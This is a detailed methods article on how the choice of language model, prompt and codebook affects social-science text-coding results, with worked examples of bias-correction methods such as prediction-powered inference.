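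Baumann and colleagues call any wrong conclusion that results from the configuration "LLM hacking", whether or not the researcher intended it. They measured how often this happens on 37 coding tasks from 21 datasets, including tweets, news articles, survey answers and party manifestos. Eighteen models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and GPT-4o families produced 13 million labels, which the researchers used to test 2,361 hypotheses.

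### From a prompt to a regression

One task uses 2,463 sentences from British party manifestos, which human coders had labelled as economically left-wing or right-wing. A researcher might use them to test whether Conservative and Labour manifestos differ in their share of right-wing sentences. Baumann and colleagues used five prompts, including two paraphrases they had generated. With 18 models, this gives 90 configurations, each producing its own set of labels.

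The labels from each configuration then go into a logistic regression:

log(P / (1 − P)) = α + βx

P is the probability that a sentence is labelled "right-wing", and x is 1 for Conservative sentences and 0 for Labour ones. A positive β means that right-wing sentences are more common in the Conservative manifestos. Baumann and colleagues ran the same regression with the human labels and treated that result as correct. A configuration's result is a Type I error if β shows a difference that is absent from the human labels, a Type II error if it misses a difference that is present in them, and a Type S error if it reverses the direction of the difference.

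The study's two main measures are risk and feasibility. Risk is how often a randomly picked configuration leads to the wrong conclusion, as could happen to a researcher who picks one reasonable configuration and accepts the result. Feasibility is the share of hypotheses for which at least one configuration gives the wrong conclusion, which a researcher could reach by trying them all and reporting the most convenient result.

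### How often one configuration is wrong

The table shows the risk for some of the models, and for labels assigned at random:

| | False positives, when there is no difference | Missed differences | Reversed differences | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
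| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. With GPT-4o, the conclusion was wrong for 26% of the hypotheses without a difference and 36% of those with one, so the overall risk was 31%. In a field where most hypotheses are false, the share of wrong conclusions would be closer to 26%.

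The smallest models led to wrong conclusions almost as often as random labels did. Larger models missed and reversed fewer differences but had about the same false positive rate. For several models and tasks, conclusions were wrong more often than they would have been with equally accurate labels whose errors were random. This suggests that some of the models' errors were differential, as in the refugee interviews.

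Risk also varied between tasks, from as low as 5% for detecting humour to above 65% for some models on tasks such as judging a tweet's ideology or a text's factuality.

Even when GPT-4o's labels gave a significant difference in the right direction, the size of the difference was off by 40% on average. Only 2.7% of these estimates were within 10% of the estimate from the human labels.

### What predicts a wrong conclusion

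Baumann and colleagues also tested which features of a configuration or hypothesis predict a wrong conclusion:

| Predictor | Share of explained variance |
|---|---|
| Whether the original analysis found a significant difference | 56.6% |
| The coding task | 20.8% |
| Distance from the significance threshold | 10.2% |
| The model's F1 on the task | 7.7% |
| The model | 2.5% |
| Whether the prompt included worked examples | 0.1% |
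| Whether the prompt was brief or detailed | 0.01% |

These are shares of the variance that the predictors explain together, which is only 15% of the total. A researcher who knew the value of every predictor still could not say with much confidence whether a particular finding was wrong.

The distance from the threshold matters because a few labels can change whether a close result is significant. Suppose two groups have 1,000 texts each, and human coders mark 240 in one and 204 in the other. The p-value is 0.053, so the difference is not significant. If a model marks one more text in the first group, p falls to 0.047, and this counts as a Type I error in the study. When the p-value from the human labels was close to 0.05, the false positive rate rose to nearly 70%.

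Researchers normally don't have human labels for all their texts, but they can see the p-value from the model's labels. Wrong conclusions were most common when that p-value was near 0.05, so a borderline result is a useful warning. But the error rate remained substantial far from 0.05, so even a very small p-value doesn't guarantee a correct conclusion.

A model with a high F1 can still produce wrong findings. On one task with 489 essays, some configurations had an F1 of 0.93 but a 50% risk of a wrong finding. The study used weighted F1, which weights each category's score by how common the category is, so poor performance on a rare category hardly lowers it. Agreement between the human coders did not predict the risk, so a model can produce wrong findings even on a task that people find easy.

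### Picking the configuration that gives the desired result

For 94.4% of the hypotheses without a real difference, at least one configuration produced a significant one. Where there was a real difference, at least one configuration missed it for 98.1% of the hypotheses, and at least one reversed it for 68.3%. At least one configuration also gave the correct conclusion for 99.2% of the hypotheses without a difference and 96.2% of those with one.

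These figures include models with about 1 billion parameters, which few careful researchers would choose. With only the seven best models, a researcher could still create a false difference for 69.7% of hypotheses and hide a real one for 68.1%. A reviewer at the time would probably have accepted any of those seven.

Prompts explain little of the risk but give a dishonest researcher a lot of freedom, because different prompts can lead to wrong conclusions on different hypotheses. Suppose that two prompts each lead to the wrong conclusion for 30 of 100 hypotheses. The prompts are equally risky, so the choice between them explains none of the variation in risk. But if only 10 of the wrong conclusions are the same for both prompts, a researcher who can pick between them can reach a wrong conclusion for 50 hypotheses, and each further prompt adds more.

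The regression behind the table also classified prompts only by whether they were detailed and whether they had examples, so it did not measure the effect of exact wording. Two paraphrases with the same level of detail counted as the same kind of prompt even if they gave different results.

Researchers could also manipulate human coding, for example by rewriting the instructions until the coders produced the desired labels. But each attempt would mean paying and training people again, and the coders would know about it.

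### How far these figures apply to current research

Baumann and colleagues treat the human labels as correct, although people make coding errors too. They removed texts on which the human coders disagreed, but this was impossible for the many datasets with only one coder per text. Where the human was wrong and the model was right, they could have counted a correct conclusion as an error.

The hypotheses were also not a sample of those that social scientists test. About half compared texts with and without a certain keyword, such as tweets that do or don't contain the word "Trump". The risk is probably lower than 31% for a researcher who expects a large difference for good theoretical reasons, and it may be higher for one who is looking for a subtle difference.

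The strongest model in the study, GPT-4o, is now several generations old. Within the Llama family, increasing the size from 8 to 70 billion parameters lowered the risk by only 5 points, but newer models differ from GPT-4o in much more than size. The exact figures are therefore out of date, but the problem remains if newer models still give different findings from the same texts.

### Headlines, bills and occupations

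Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, compared OpenAI models from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-5-mini. They explain why the choice of model affects a regression in which the label is the outcome:

β = β* + λ

Here β* is the coefficient that correct labels would give, and λ is the coefficient from a regression of the labelling errors on the same explanatory variables. In a comparison of two groups, λ is how far the labelling errors shift the measured gap. Each model and prompt has its own λ. Yang and Wang call the choice of model "an implicit choice of a particular error profile".

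Ludwig and colleagues had five models label financial news headlines from 2019 as positive, negative or neutral for the company, using nine different prompts. Some prompts gave the model a role, such as an expert in finance, and others asked it to think step by step. The researchers estimated how the labels related to the company's share returns. For returns over ten days, the coefficient for a positive headline ranged from −1.58 at the 5th percentile of the model and prompt combinations to 1.19 at the 95th. Depending on the combination, a researcher could therefore have reported that good news comes before losses or that it comes before gains.

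The regression design may explain part of this spread. The models also rated how important each headline was, and the regression let the effect of a positive label vary with that rating. The reported coefficient is therefore the effect at an importance of zero, and the models may have used the importance scale differently.

The results were more stable when four models labelled the policy topics of 10,000 bills in the US Congress. Ludwig and colleagues list 15 relationships between a bill's topic and its origin, such as whether Democrats are more likely to sponsor health bills. The middle 90% of the estimates included both clearly positive and clearly negative values for only one of the 15. The estimates varied more in size than in sign, and the estimated difference for Democrats and health bills ranged from 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points.

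Newer models can also disagree on tasks that require more judgement. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* had three frontier models rate how exposed various work tasks are to AI. All three used the same tasks and scoring rules, but one model's average exposure score was 3.6 times another's, and agreement between models was as low as 57%. When the paper used the scores to estimate effects on employment outcomes, the county-level estimate was significantly negative with one model's scores and positive but not significant with another's. The difference in sign matters less than it might seem, because an insignificant positive estimate may be compatible with a small negative effect. But a researcher who used only one model would not have seen that the result depended on the choice of model.

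*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) kept the regression fixed and changed only the language model that measured the outcome. Most of the models' measures biased the estimates.

*Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) repeated a published study with many combinations of models, prompts and statistical methods. Most estimates had the same direction as the original finding. The choice of model seemed to explain much of the variation in their size, with Gemma 3 and Llama 3 giving consistently lower estimates than the others. Some combinations produced so few usable labels that the regression failed or the confidence interval was too wide to be informative.

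The direction of a finding often stays the same when the model changes, but its size is much less stable. The direction is most likely to change when the effect is small or the category is open to interpretation.

### Texts the model has already seen

The texts a researcher studies may have been in the model's training data, along with their published labels or reports of what happened afterwards. Ludwig and colleagues call this training leakage. They gave GPT-4o the first half of congressional bill descriptions and financial headlines to complete, and some of the completions matched the original word for word. Bill descriptions contain many stock phrases, so the model could guess them well without having been trained on them, but an exact headline about a company's share price target is harder to guess. Telling the model to ignore information after a certain date made almost no difference.

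Leakage is most serious when a researcher uses a model to predict an outcome from text. A model trained on text about a company's later share price can appear to forecast that price from an old headline. Ludwig and colleagues therefore require that the test texts not overlap with the training data. The safest way to do this is to use a model with published weights and test it on texts written after its release.

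They consider leakage easier to control in coding tasks. If the researcher labels every text in the population of interest, or a random sample of them, the texts the model has seen are not overrepresented. The researcher then mainly needs a validation sample to measure the labelling errors. Private interviews are unlikely to be in the training data unless someone has published the transcripts.

A model's accuracy on a published dataset can be misleading if its training data included the human labels. The datasets in the study by Baumann and colleagues were public, so their labels may have been in some models' training data. If so, those models could do worse on new interviews than the study suggests.

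### Matching the labels without following the definitions

A model can often assign the right label from the category's name alone. It already associates the word "protest" with certain events, and may use that association instead of the researcher's definition. Researchers usually put their codebook in the prompt and assume that the model applies its definitions.

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* by attaching each definition to a different label. For example, the definition of a march might appear under the label "rally". A model that follows the codebook should then label a march "rally", while one that relies on the names will still label it "march". The table shows the results for Mistral-7B, averaged over ten rearrangements:

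| | Followed the new definition | Kept the original label |
|---|---|---|
| US protest reports | 10.8% | 55.8% |
| Political violence in Pakistan | 12.9% | 20.9% |
| Party manifestos | 3.2% | 30.3% |

In the remaining cases, the model gave another label or no valid one. In a smaller test, Llama 3.3, which is ten times as large, followed the new definitions for about a quarter of the protest and violence reports and none of the manifesto sentences.

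This is an extreme test. A human coder who found the definition of a march under "rally" might assume it was a mistake and ignore it. The test doesn't show how models handle more realistic changes, such as a slightly narrower definition of "protest". Mistral-7B is also a small, older model, so current models may follow unusual definitions better.

Giving the models the full codebook did not improve their ordinary accuracy scores on the protest reports. Mistral had an F1 of 0.67 with only the category names and 0.66 with the full codebook, while Llama 3.3 had scores of 0.66 and 0.65. On the reports of political violence, however, the codebook raised Llama's F1 from 0.59 to 0.70.

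Mishra and colleagues tested the effect of training on labelled examples in six combinations of model and dataset. In all six, training made the model more accurate with the original codebook, but the model also kept the original labels more often when the definitions changed. Only one combination showed a reliable increase in following the new definitions. A researcher who revises a codebook and reuses a model trained on the old labels may therefore still be measuring the old concept.

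Worked examples in the prompt had more influence. When the examples matched the rearranged definitions, Mistral's F1 under the new rules rose from 0.22 to 0.57 on the protest reports and from 0.37 to 0.74 on the violence reports. Researchers who change a definition should therefore change the examples too.

Sometimes the codebook is flawed. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, examined why models disagreed with the human labels for two published codebooks. The codebook for political violence defined an assassination as a deliberate attack on a chosen target, but a clarification told coders to use the label whenever a body was found with bullet wounds. A model that applied the clarification would label unexplained killings as assassinations. After Tai and Li fixed this and rewrote the vague "other" category, Llama 3.3's F1 for "other" rose from 0.43 to 0.54 in texts they had not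 used to find the problems.

The original coders may have avoided such problems by discussing doubtful cases. Halterman and Keith point out in *What is a protest anyway?* that human coders would ask what an undefined category means, while a language model can use the category without a definition. The model's labels then look complete even though the researcher never decided what to measure.

Improving the codebook for one model can make it worse for another. The second codebook in Tai and Li's study covered politicians who claim or share credit for decisions at European summits. A revision based on the errors of Google's Gemma 4 raised Gemma's F1 for shared credit by 0.04 but lowered Llama's by 0.03. Researchers therefore need to recheck a codebook before using it with a different model.

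### Fixing the configuration in advance

Researchers can guard against picking a convenient result by preregistering the study, which means publishing the hypothesis and the analysis plan before seeing the results. For a study that uses a language model, the plan should include the exact model version, the full prompt, the settings, and the rule for handling invalid answers. If the researcher wants to compare several configurations first, the plan can state how to choose between them, for instance by accuracy on a validation sample.

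Preregistration stops researchers from choosing between results, but it does not make the labels more accurate. Baumann and colleagues found that an honest researcher who preregistered GPT-4o with a randomly chosen prompt would still have reached the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. They also tested 21 ways of using human-coded samples to reduce this risk.

A dishonest researcher could also try many prompts in private and register only the one that gives the desired result. A stricter version of preregistration guards against this by using a model that doesn't exist yet. The researcher develops the prompt on current models, registers it with a list of acceptable future models, and runs the final analysis on the first one released. The researcher cannot have tried the prompt on that model, although a bias that current and future models share would still carry over. The new model also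 needs its own validation, because the prompt may not work as well on it.

If researchers register a commercial model, the company may later withdraw it, and others then cannot rerun the analysis with the same configuration. A model with downloadable weights avoids this problem if the researcher keeps a copy.

### Reporting every configuration

Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers report results from every configuration they tried. A multiverse analysis runs every reasonable combination of model and prompt and reports the full range of estimates. This is cheap with language models and shows readers whether a finding depends on one model or one phrasing.

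The researcher still has to decide which models and prompts are reasonable to include. Including many weak models can make a solid finding look uncertain, while a fragile finding can look solid if the researcher leaves out models that contradict it. Preregistering the list of configurations helps prevent both. The researcher should also set a rule in advance for drawing a conclusion from mixed results. Ludwig and colleagues ask what anyone would have learned if 60% of configurations gave a positive relationship and 40% a negative one.

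A simple rule is to accept a difference only if the results from two models both show it. If both models had GPT-4o's error rates and their errors were independent, this rule would reduce false positives from 26% to 7%, but it would raise the share of real differences that the study failed to detect correctly from 36% to 59%. The errors are not independent, because models are trained on much of the same text, so the reduction in false positives would be smaller.

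Agreement between configurations is also limited evidence that the labels are correct, because models can share errors. A multiverse analysis with the 19 models in Törnberg's experiment would have shown a stable result for the professional tone of African American English, but not whether human readers would agree. Disagreement is more informative, because it proves that at least some of the labels are wrong.

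## Are human coders the right standard?

Most of the error rates so far count a model's label as wrong if it differs from a human coder's. But the coder may be wrong, or the text and the codebook may allow either label.

Human coders make mistakes often enough to matter. In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) reread 50 reports of US protests that the small model Mistral-7B had labelled. They judged the model correct on 24 of them. In five of the other 26 cases, the mistake was in the published human label.

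Some sentences have no clearly correct label. In a parliamentary debate, an MP who praises a colleague's "distinguished record" may be expressing a feeling or just following custom. If the codebook for "emotive rhetoric" does not mention courtesies, two careful coders can label the sentence differently without either making a mistake.

### Fourteen studies coded again

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested how much of the disagreement between people and models comes from ambiguity. They took one yes/no category and 100 random texts from each of 14 published political science studies. Thirteen models, from Mistral 7B (released in 2024) to GPT-5.5 (released in April 2026), labelled all 1,400 texts. Nakamura, Tan and Yean, all doctoral students, also labelled them, using identical codebooks. They did not practise together or discuss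 difficult texts, because the models would not have had access to what they agreed.

The students agreed far more on some categories than on others:

| Category | Agreement between pairs of students | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Negative campaigning | 99% | 0.87 |
| Fiscal policy | 88% | 0.73 |
| Commercial issues | 90% | 0.37 |
| An adversary's domestic politics | 64% | 0.27 |
| Emotive rhetoric | 53% | −0.02 |

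Alpha is low for commercial issues despite 90% agreement because the category is rare. The students agreed on emotive rhetoric no more often than chance would predict.

Nakamura and colleagues split the studies into two groups of seven by the students' alpha, and compared it with the average alpha between each model and the students:

| | Higher-agreement studies | Lower-agreement studies |
|---|---|---|
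| Between students | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Between students and models, except Mistral 7B | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

In the lower-agreement studies, all 12 models agreed with the students more than the students agreed with each other. This can happen if the students occasionally made mistakes. Two people who are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, agree on 82% of yes/no labels, while a coder who is always right agrees with each of them on 90%. But part of the models' advantage may come from how the studies were grouped, because choosing those with the lowest human agreement also selects ones where the students happened to disagree unusually often. Across all 14 studies, the students' average alpha was 0.45, well within the range of the models' results.

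Crowd workers agreed with the students less than the models did. Nakamura and colleagues recruited 165 people online and gave each of them 20 texts from one study. Half were texts on which the models disagreed most. On these 20 texts, the average alpha with the students was 0.20 for crowd workers and 0.33 for models. The models were closer to the students in 11 of the 14 studies. Labels from untrained crowd workers are therefore a weak standard for judging a current model.

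### Texts that divide both people and models

The students split two to one on 395 of the 1,400 texts, and the models disagreed with each other more on those texts. In the higher-agreement studies, two randomly picked models gave different labels about 8% of the time when the students were unanimous and 25% when they split. The figures for the other studies were almost the same.

Nakamura and colleagues asked political scientists who specialised in the subjects of two of the studies to label 20 texts from each. Even these specialists agreed with one another only 60% of the time on the texts where the models agreed least, compared with 93% where the models agreed most. Researchers can therefore use disagreement between models to help find passages that need discussion.

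Running one model several times is a less dependable way to find the texts that divided the students. Over ten runs at a high temperature, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B changed its label at least once on 41% of those texts and 11% of the others. Google's Gemma 3 27B changed its label on only 2% and 1%, so a model can label a text the same way every time even when the right label is unclear.

A better codebook can remove some of the ambiguity. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook for one of the 14 studies, which used records of what US officials told their leaders during Cold War crises. They added clearer definitions, explicit rules on what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. When the students labelled the same texts again, their alpha rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Several models reached alphas between 0.54 and 0.64 with the students, although Mistral 7B and another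 small model did worse with the longer instructions.

The students had written the new rules and seen the texts before, so their improvement may overstate the effect of the codebook. The results for other coders are more convincing. Most of the recent models improved, and separate groups of crowd workers disagreed less among themselves with the new codebook than with the old one.

The same problem arises outside political science. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) found too little agreement on evaluative language for either human or model labels to be reliable training data. One reason was that the guidelines did not specify whether to label implied judgements as well as explicit ones. The human annotators were also not native speakers of English, the language of the texts.

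### What similar agreement cannot show

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that there is "little empirical basis for preferring attentive human coding on annotation quality alone". Their results support this for the average text and for untrained coders. Hill and colleagues' focus group is consistent with this conclusion, since models and human analysts agreed with an expert panel about equally often, although they may still have made different errors.

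Human coders and models may share errors. In the Austrian party experiment, the names of the Greens and the Freedom Party swayed models in the same direction as human coders, so some of the agreement between their labels would have come from a shared bias.

Errors can also be equally frequent but have different effects. Suppose two people code 100 passages, 50 from refugees and 50 from hosts, and disagree on ten, with no pattern. A model's labels also differ from one person's on ten passages, but all ten are refugee passages wrongly marked as expressing religious aspirations. Agreement is 90% in both comparisons, yet the model's errors add 20 percentage points to the difference between refugees and hosts in how often they express religious aspirations.

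Smaller group errors would be very hard to notice in samples of 100. The main comparisons by Nakamura and colleagues also separate easy texts from difficult ones but do not separate groups of speakers.

Ambiguity does not explain all the disagreement, either. When two students gave a text the same label, the models matched the third student 89% of the time in the higher-agreement studies and 81% in the others. When the two students differed, the figures were 66% and 65%. These results and the number of split texts imply that the average model contradicted all three students on roughly 7% of their unanimous texts in the higher-agreement studies and 10% in the others. The students could all be wrong about some of these texts, but a researcher should not assume that the model's label is as defensible as theirs. The average includes weak models, so the best ones probably contradicted the students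 less often.

The choice of coders matters too. The students had a stake in the result and no special training in most of the subjects, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more. The students compared their labels with those of the original coders in three studies and found no sign that they disagreed with them more than with each other. Most of the codebooks were new, and GPT-5.5 helped draft them from the published articles, which may have made them easier for models to follow. Nakamura and colleagues found broadly similar results for the strongest models on three further datasets with codebooks written by other researchers.

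For a study that counts labels, trained people are still a useful standard if the researcher also checks how much they disagree. At least two people can code the same passages independently. If discussing a disagreement shows that one of them overlooked something, they can correct the label. If it shows that the rule was unclear, they can revise the codebook and recode the earlier passages. Some passages will still have two defensible labels, and the analysis can allow for them by reporting a range of estimates.

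### Concepts that researchers define themselves

Models have a harder task when a study uses an ordinary word in an unusual sense. Halterman and Keith give the example of two political datasets, one of which counts rallies in support of a person or cause as protests while the other does not. A model that labels such a rally "protest" could be right for the first dataset and wrong for the second.

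They tested small models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, on three existing codebooks. The table gives F1 scores, weighted by how common each category is:

| | Always choosing the commonest category | Better of two models, untrained | Mistral-7B after training on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political violence in Pakistan (12 categories) | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| US protests (8 categories) | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
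| Party manifestos (142 categories) | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.38 |

Some mistakes broke explicit rules. The manifesto codebook excludes education from the category for expanding welfare, but Mistral-7B suggested that category for a sentence in favour of spending more on education. In another test, Halterman and Keith added a rule to the codebook that a category did not apply if the document discussed an elephant, and added a sentence about elephants to the document. They also tried each change alone. A model that followed the codebook would change its label only when both changes were made. The two models they tested did poorly.

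These results are old, and Halterman and Keith expected newer models to surpass them. Nakamura and colleagues later used the same Pakistan codebook on 100 reports. The alpha between the published labels and the model's was 0.64 for GPT-5.5 and 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 0.46 for the three students. These figures are not directly comparable with the F1 scores, but they show that current models can apply a detailed codebook better than people with no practice using it. However, the newer models' training data may have included the published labels. Nakamura and colleagues did not repeat the test with 142 categories.

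Current models respond to changes in definition. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) gave three models competing definitions of six concepts, including terrorism, hate speech and fake news. Depending on the model and concept, a new definition changed between 2.9% and 61% of the labels, while merely rewording a definition changed between 1.4% and 22.2%. The effect of a new definition was 1.8 to 7 times that of rewording. However, a changed label may still be wrong under the new definition.

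Specialised and subjective categories still need the most careful checking. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) reviews earlier tests in which models often matched or outperformed crowd workers on fairly objective tasks but had more difficulty with subjective judgements and specialised vocabulary.

Researchers often don't define the labels they use. Of the papers reviewed in *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026), only three put detailed inclusion and exclusion rules in their prompts. One prompt asked whether a text was "offensive" without explaining the word. If a model and a person disagree about such a label, the study has no definition for deciding which of them is wrong.

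### Research without a correct label

A clearer codebook helps only if the researcher wants everyone to read a passage the same way, and many qualitative researchers do not want this. In reflexive thematic analysis, which Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke developed, researchers treat their own perspective as a resource for interpreting the data. Braun and Clarke "reject the notion that coding can ever be accurate", because meaning "is not fixed within data" (quoted in Glessmer, 2026).

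Braun and Clarke distinguish a topic summary, such as good experiences of healthcare, from a theme that interprets what those experiences meant, such as "validation of my personhood". A second coder can check whether a passage mentions a good experience. An interpretive theme is a claim about what many passages mean together, and readers judge it by how well the researcher supports it.

*To Police or to Guide* (2026), an interview study of computer science teachers' policies on AI, follows this approach. Its three researchers describe how they reached their themes and how their own positions may have affected the analysis, instead of reporting agreement between coders. They do not present the themes as representative of a wider population.

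In *We reject the use of generative artificial intelligence for reflexive qualitative research* (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025), 419 researchers from 32 countries argue that reflexive qualitative research requires "a subjective, positioned, and reflexive researcher". "Positioned" means that the researcher's background and relationship to the participants affect what she notices and how she interprets it. The signatories reject generative AI at every stage of reflexive analysis, including the first round of coding. On this view, a model that produced the same codes as a person would still not have done the analysis, so its accuracy is irrelevant. They also object on grounds of social and environmental justice, and a more accurate model would not resolve those objections.

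Nguyen and Welch argue more broadly in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Data Analysis* (2026) that interpreting meaning is "an inherently human capability" and that language models only reproduce patterns in text. They attribute this limit to the models' basic design, so they do not expect better prompts or larger models to remove it. Glessmer (2025), in *Currently reading Nguyen & Welch (2025)*, quotes their further objection that presenting better prompts as the solution blames users for poor results.

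*To Vibe Research or Not to Vibe Research?* (2026) reports that Nguyen and Welch also found that most claims about the benefits of these tools came from software companies, start-ups and early adopters without expertise in qualitative research. This is a good reason to ask for independent tests, although it does not show that the claims are false.

### Replies to the interpretive objection

De Paoli replies that the critics are asking the wrong question and that researchers should judge the results, since nobody can directly observe understanding in other people either. Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a test of whether people could distinguish a machine's answers from a person's. De Paoli similarly asks whether a researcher working with a model can produce an analysis "close enough to that of a human analyst".

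In his reanalysis of the parenting interviews, De Paoli found a sample of GPT-4o's quotations in the data and also compared the model's themes with those of the original study. GPT-4o produced separate themes for parents and practitioners, and he matched them to nine of the 11 themes he lists from the original. One of the two missing themes, the impact of trauma, appeared when he analysed both groups together. But he made the matches himself, mainly from the themes' names, and some are loose, such as the match between the original theme "lack of insight" and "professional support challenges".

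De Paoli's test is a better response to Nguyen and Welch than to the letter. Researchers can compare results to test the claim that a model cannot produce useful themes, but no result can refute the claim that analysis is something a situated person does. Similarity to the original themes is also a poor measure of quality in reflexive research. De Paoli accepts that analysts differ, but his test still uses a human analysis as the standard.

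Other replies defend a role for models, but not as the sole interpreters. In *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, Greenhalgh shares many of the letter's concerns but distinguishes AI-led analysis from work in which a person keeps authority over the interpretation. For instance, a researcher might use a model to find passages that contradict her theme, then read them and decide what they mean. The letter would still exclude this use from reflexive analysis.

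Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Positions*, warn that rejecting generative AI completely could isolate the field and prevent qualitative methods from developing. *Should generative AI be used in reflexive qualitative research?* adds that "generative AI" covers many models, some of which researchers can run and configure on their own computers. Running a model locally helps address objections to commercial secrecy and protect confidential interviews, but it does not make the model a situated researcher.

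Times Higher Education's *Qualitative researchers’ AI rejection is based on identity, not reason* criticises the letter's absolute wording. It argues that qualitative research influences whose experiences institutions take into account, so excluding a tool can affect who is heard. That could be true if models let researchers read interviews they would otherwise leave unread. But models can also leave people out, as in the summaries that omitted a death or an account of abuse.

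### Where the measurement-error view fits

Researchers who use the phrase "qualitative analysis" may mean very different kinds of work. Braun and Clarke call interpretive, reflexive research "Big Q" and more descriptive work, which often uses a fixed codebook and checks agreement, "small q". The letter rejects generative AI for Big Q research and accepts that word-counting forms of content analysis can be automated. The refugee interviews could support either kind:

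| What the researcher does | What can be wrong |
|---|---|
| Counts how often refugees and hosts voice religious aspirations, using a fixed definition | The labels, and therefore the difference between the groups |
| Develops a codebook by reading interviews, then applies it to the rest | The labels in the second stage; the choice of categories is a matter of judgement |
| Interprets what hope means to parents who cannot return home | Quotations, facts about the speaker and any counts, but not the theme in the sense of a wrong label |

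A theme can be poor even when there is no correct answer to check it against. The researcher may ignore contrary passages, claim more than the interviews support, or fail to explain how her own views affected the interpretation. Error rates do not measure these faults, and a high kappa does not rule them out.

The same project can move from interpretation to claims about frequency. A researcher might interpret religious hopes as a way for displaced families to keep a standing that no government can take from them. If she then writes that most refugee parents express such hopes, she needs a definition that others can apply, a defensible sample of parents, and an estimate of the labelling errors.

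## Can the errors be corrected with a small sample coded by people?

Researchers can use a validation sample both to measure how often a model is wrong and to correct their results. People code some of the texts, and the researchers adjust the model's result by the difference between the human labels and the model's labels on those texts. This works even if the model is inaccurate and its error rates differ between groups. But the texts that people code must be chosen at random, and the methods treat the human labels as correct.

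### Prediction-powered inference

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference in 2023. To estimate a share, the researcher first averages the model's labels over all the texts. In the validation sample, she then subtracts the model's label from the human label for each text and averages these differences. The corrected share is the sum of the two averages:

corrected share = average model label (all texts) + average of (human label − model label) (validation sample)

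Suppose a model with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 labels 5,000 passages. It marks 26% of them as religious aspirations, although the true share is 20%. People then code another 500 passages drawn at random from the same interviews, and the model labels these too. In a typical sample, the model wrongly marks 40 passages and misses 10. If a marked passage counts as 1 and an unmarked one as 0, the human code minus the model's label is −1 for each of the 40, +1 for each of the 10 and 0 for the rest. The average difference is −30/500, or −6 percentage points. Adding this to the model's 26% gives a corrected share of 20%.

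The correction is itself an estimate and would vary from sample to sample. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the variance of the result:

variance = (variance of the model's labels) / N + (variance of the differences) / n

N is the number of texts that only the model labels, and n is the number that people also code. In the example, the variance is 0.1924/5,000 + 0.0964/500 = 0.00023, and its square root, the standard error, is 1.5 percentage points. Most of the variance comes from the second term, so labelling another 50,000 passages with the model would hardly reduce the standard error.

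### Deciding how much to rely on the model

The researcher could also ignore the model and use only the 500 human labels, which would give a standard error of 1.8 points. Adding the model's labels reduces this error because they can show that the sample is unusual. If the sample contains 22% true cases instead of 20%, the model will probably also mark a larger share of passages in the sample than in the other 5,000, and the researcher can adjust for that.

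A later version of the method adds a weight, w, for the model's labels:

corrected share = average human label (sample) + w × (average model label, all texts − average model label, sample)

With w = 1 this is the original method, and with w = 0 it uses only the human labels. The result is unbiased for any fixed weight. The best weight depends on how closely the model's labels follow the human ones, and it is 0.60 in the example. Typical results for the four approaches are:

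| | Estimate | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's labels, uncorrected | 26% | 0.6 | 24.8% to 27.2% |
| 500 human labels alone | 20% | 1.8 | 16.5% to 23.5% |
| Corrected, w = 1 | 20% | 1.5 | 17.0% to 23.0% |
| Corrected, best weight | 20% | 1.3 | 17.5% to 22.5% |

The uncorrected estimate has the narrowest interval, but that interval doesn't contain the true share.

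The weight matters most for rare categories. If only 2% of passages were true cases, the same model would make so many false positives that the original method would have a standard error of 1.4 points, compared with 0.6 for the human labels alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that a suitable weight can guarantee a variance no higher than that of the human labels alone. In practice, researchers have to estimate the weight from the sample, which adds some error when the sample is small.

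The same approach works for regression. In the linear case, the researcher regresses the model's labels on the explanatory variables, then uses the validation sample to regress the human codes minus the model's labels on the same variables, and adds the two sets of coefficients. The second regression picks up errors that differ between groups, such as more false positives for refugees than for hosts.

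### Design-based supervised learning

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a related method for social scientists, called design-based supervised learning. It replaces the label of each text with a corrected outcome:

corrected outcome = prediction + (R / π) × (human label − prediction)

R is 1 if people coded the text and 0 if they didn't, and π is the probability that the text was chosen for coding. An uncoded text keeps its prediction, while a coded text gets a correction that also represents similar texts outside the sample.

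Suppose people code 500 of the 5,000 passages, so π is 0.1, and the prediction is simply the model's label. If the model marked a passage and the person did not, the corrected outcome is 1 + 10 × (0 − 1) = −9. If the person marked a passage and the model did not, the corrected outcome is 0 + 10 × (1 − 0) = 10. All other passages keep the model's label. The model marked 1,300 passages, and the sample contains 40 false positives and 10 misses. The corrected outcomes therefore add up to 1,300 − 400 + 100 = 1,000, or 20% of the 5,000 passages.

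A value of −9 makes no sense as the label of a single passage. The corrected outcomes are useful only in averages and regressions. A researcher who needs the right label for a particular interview still has to read that interview.

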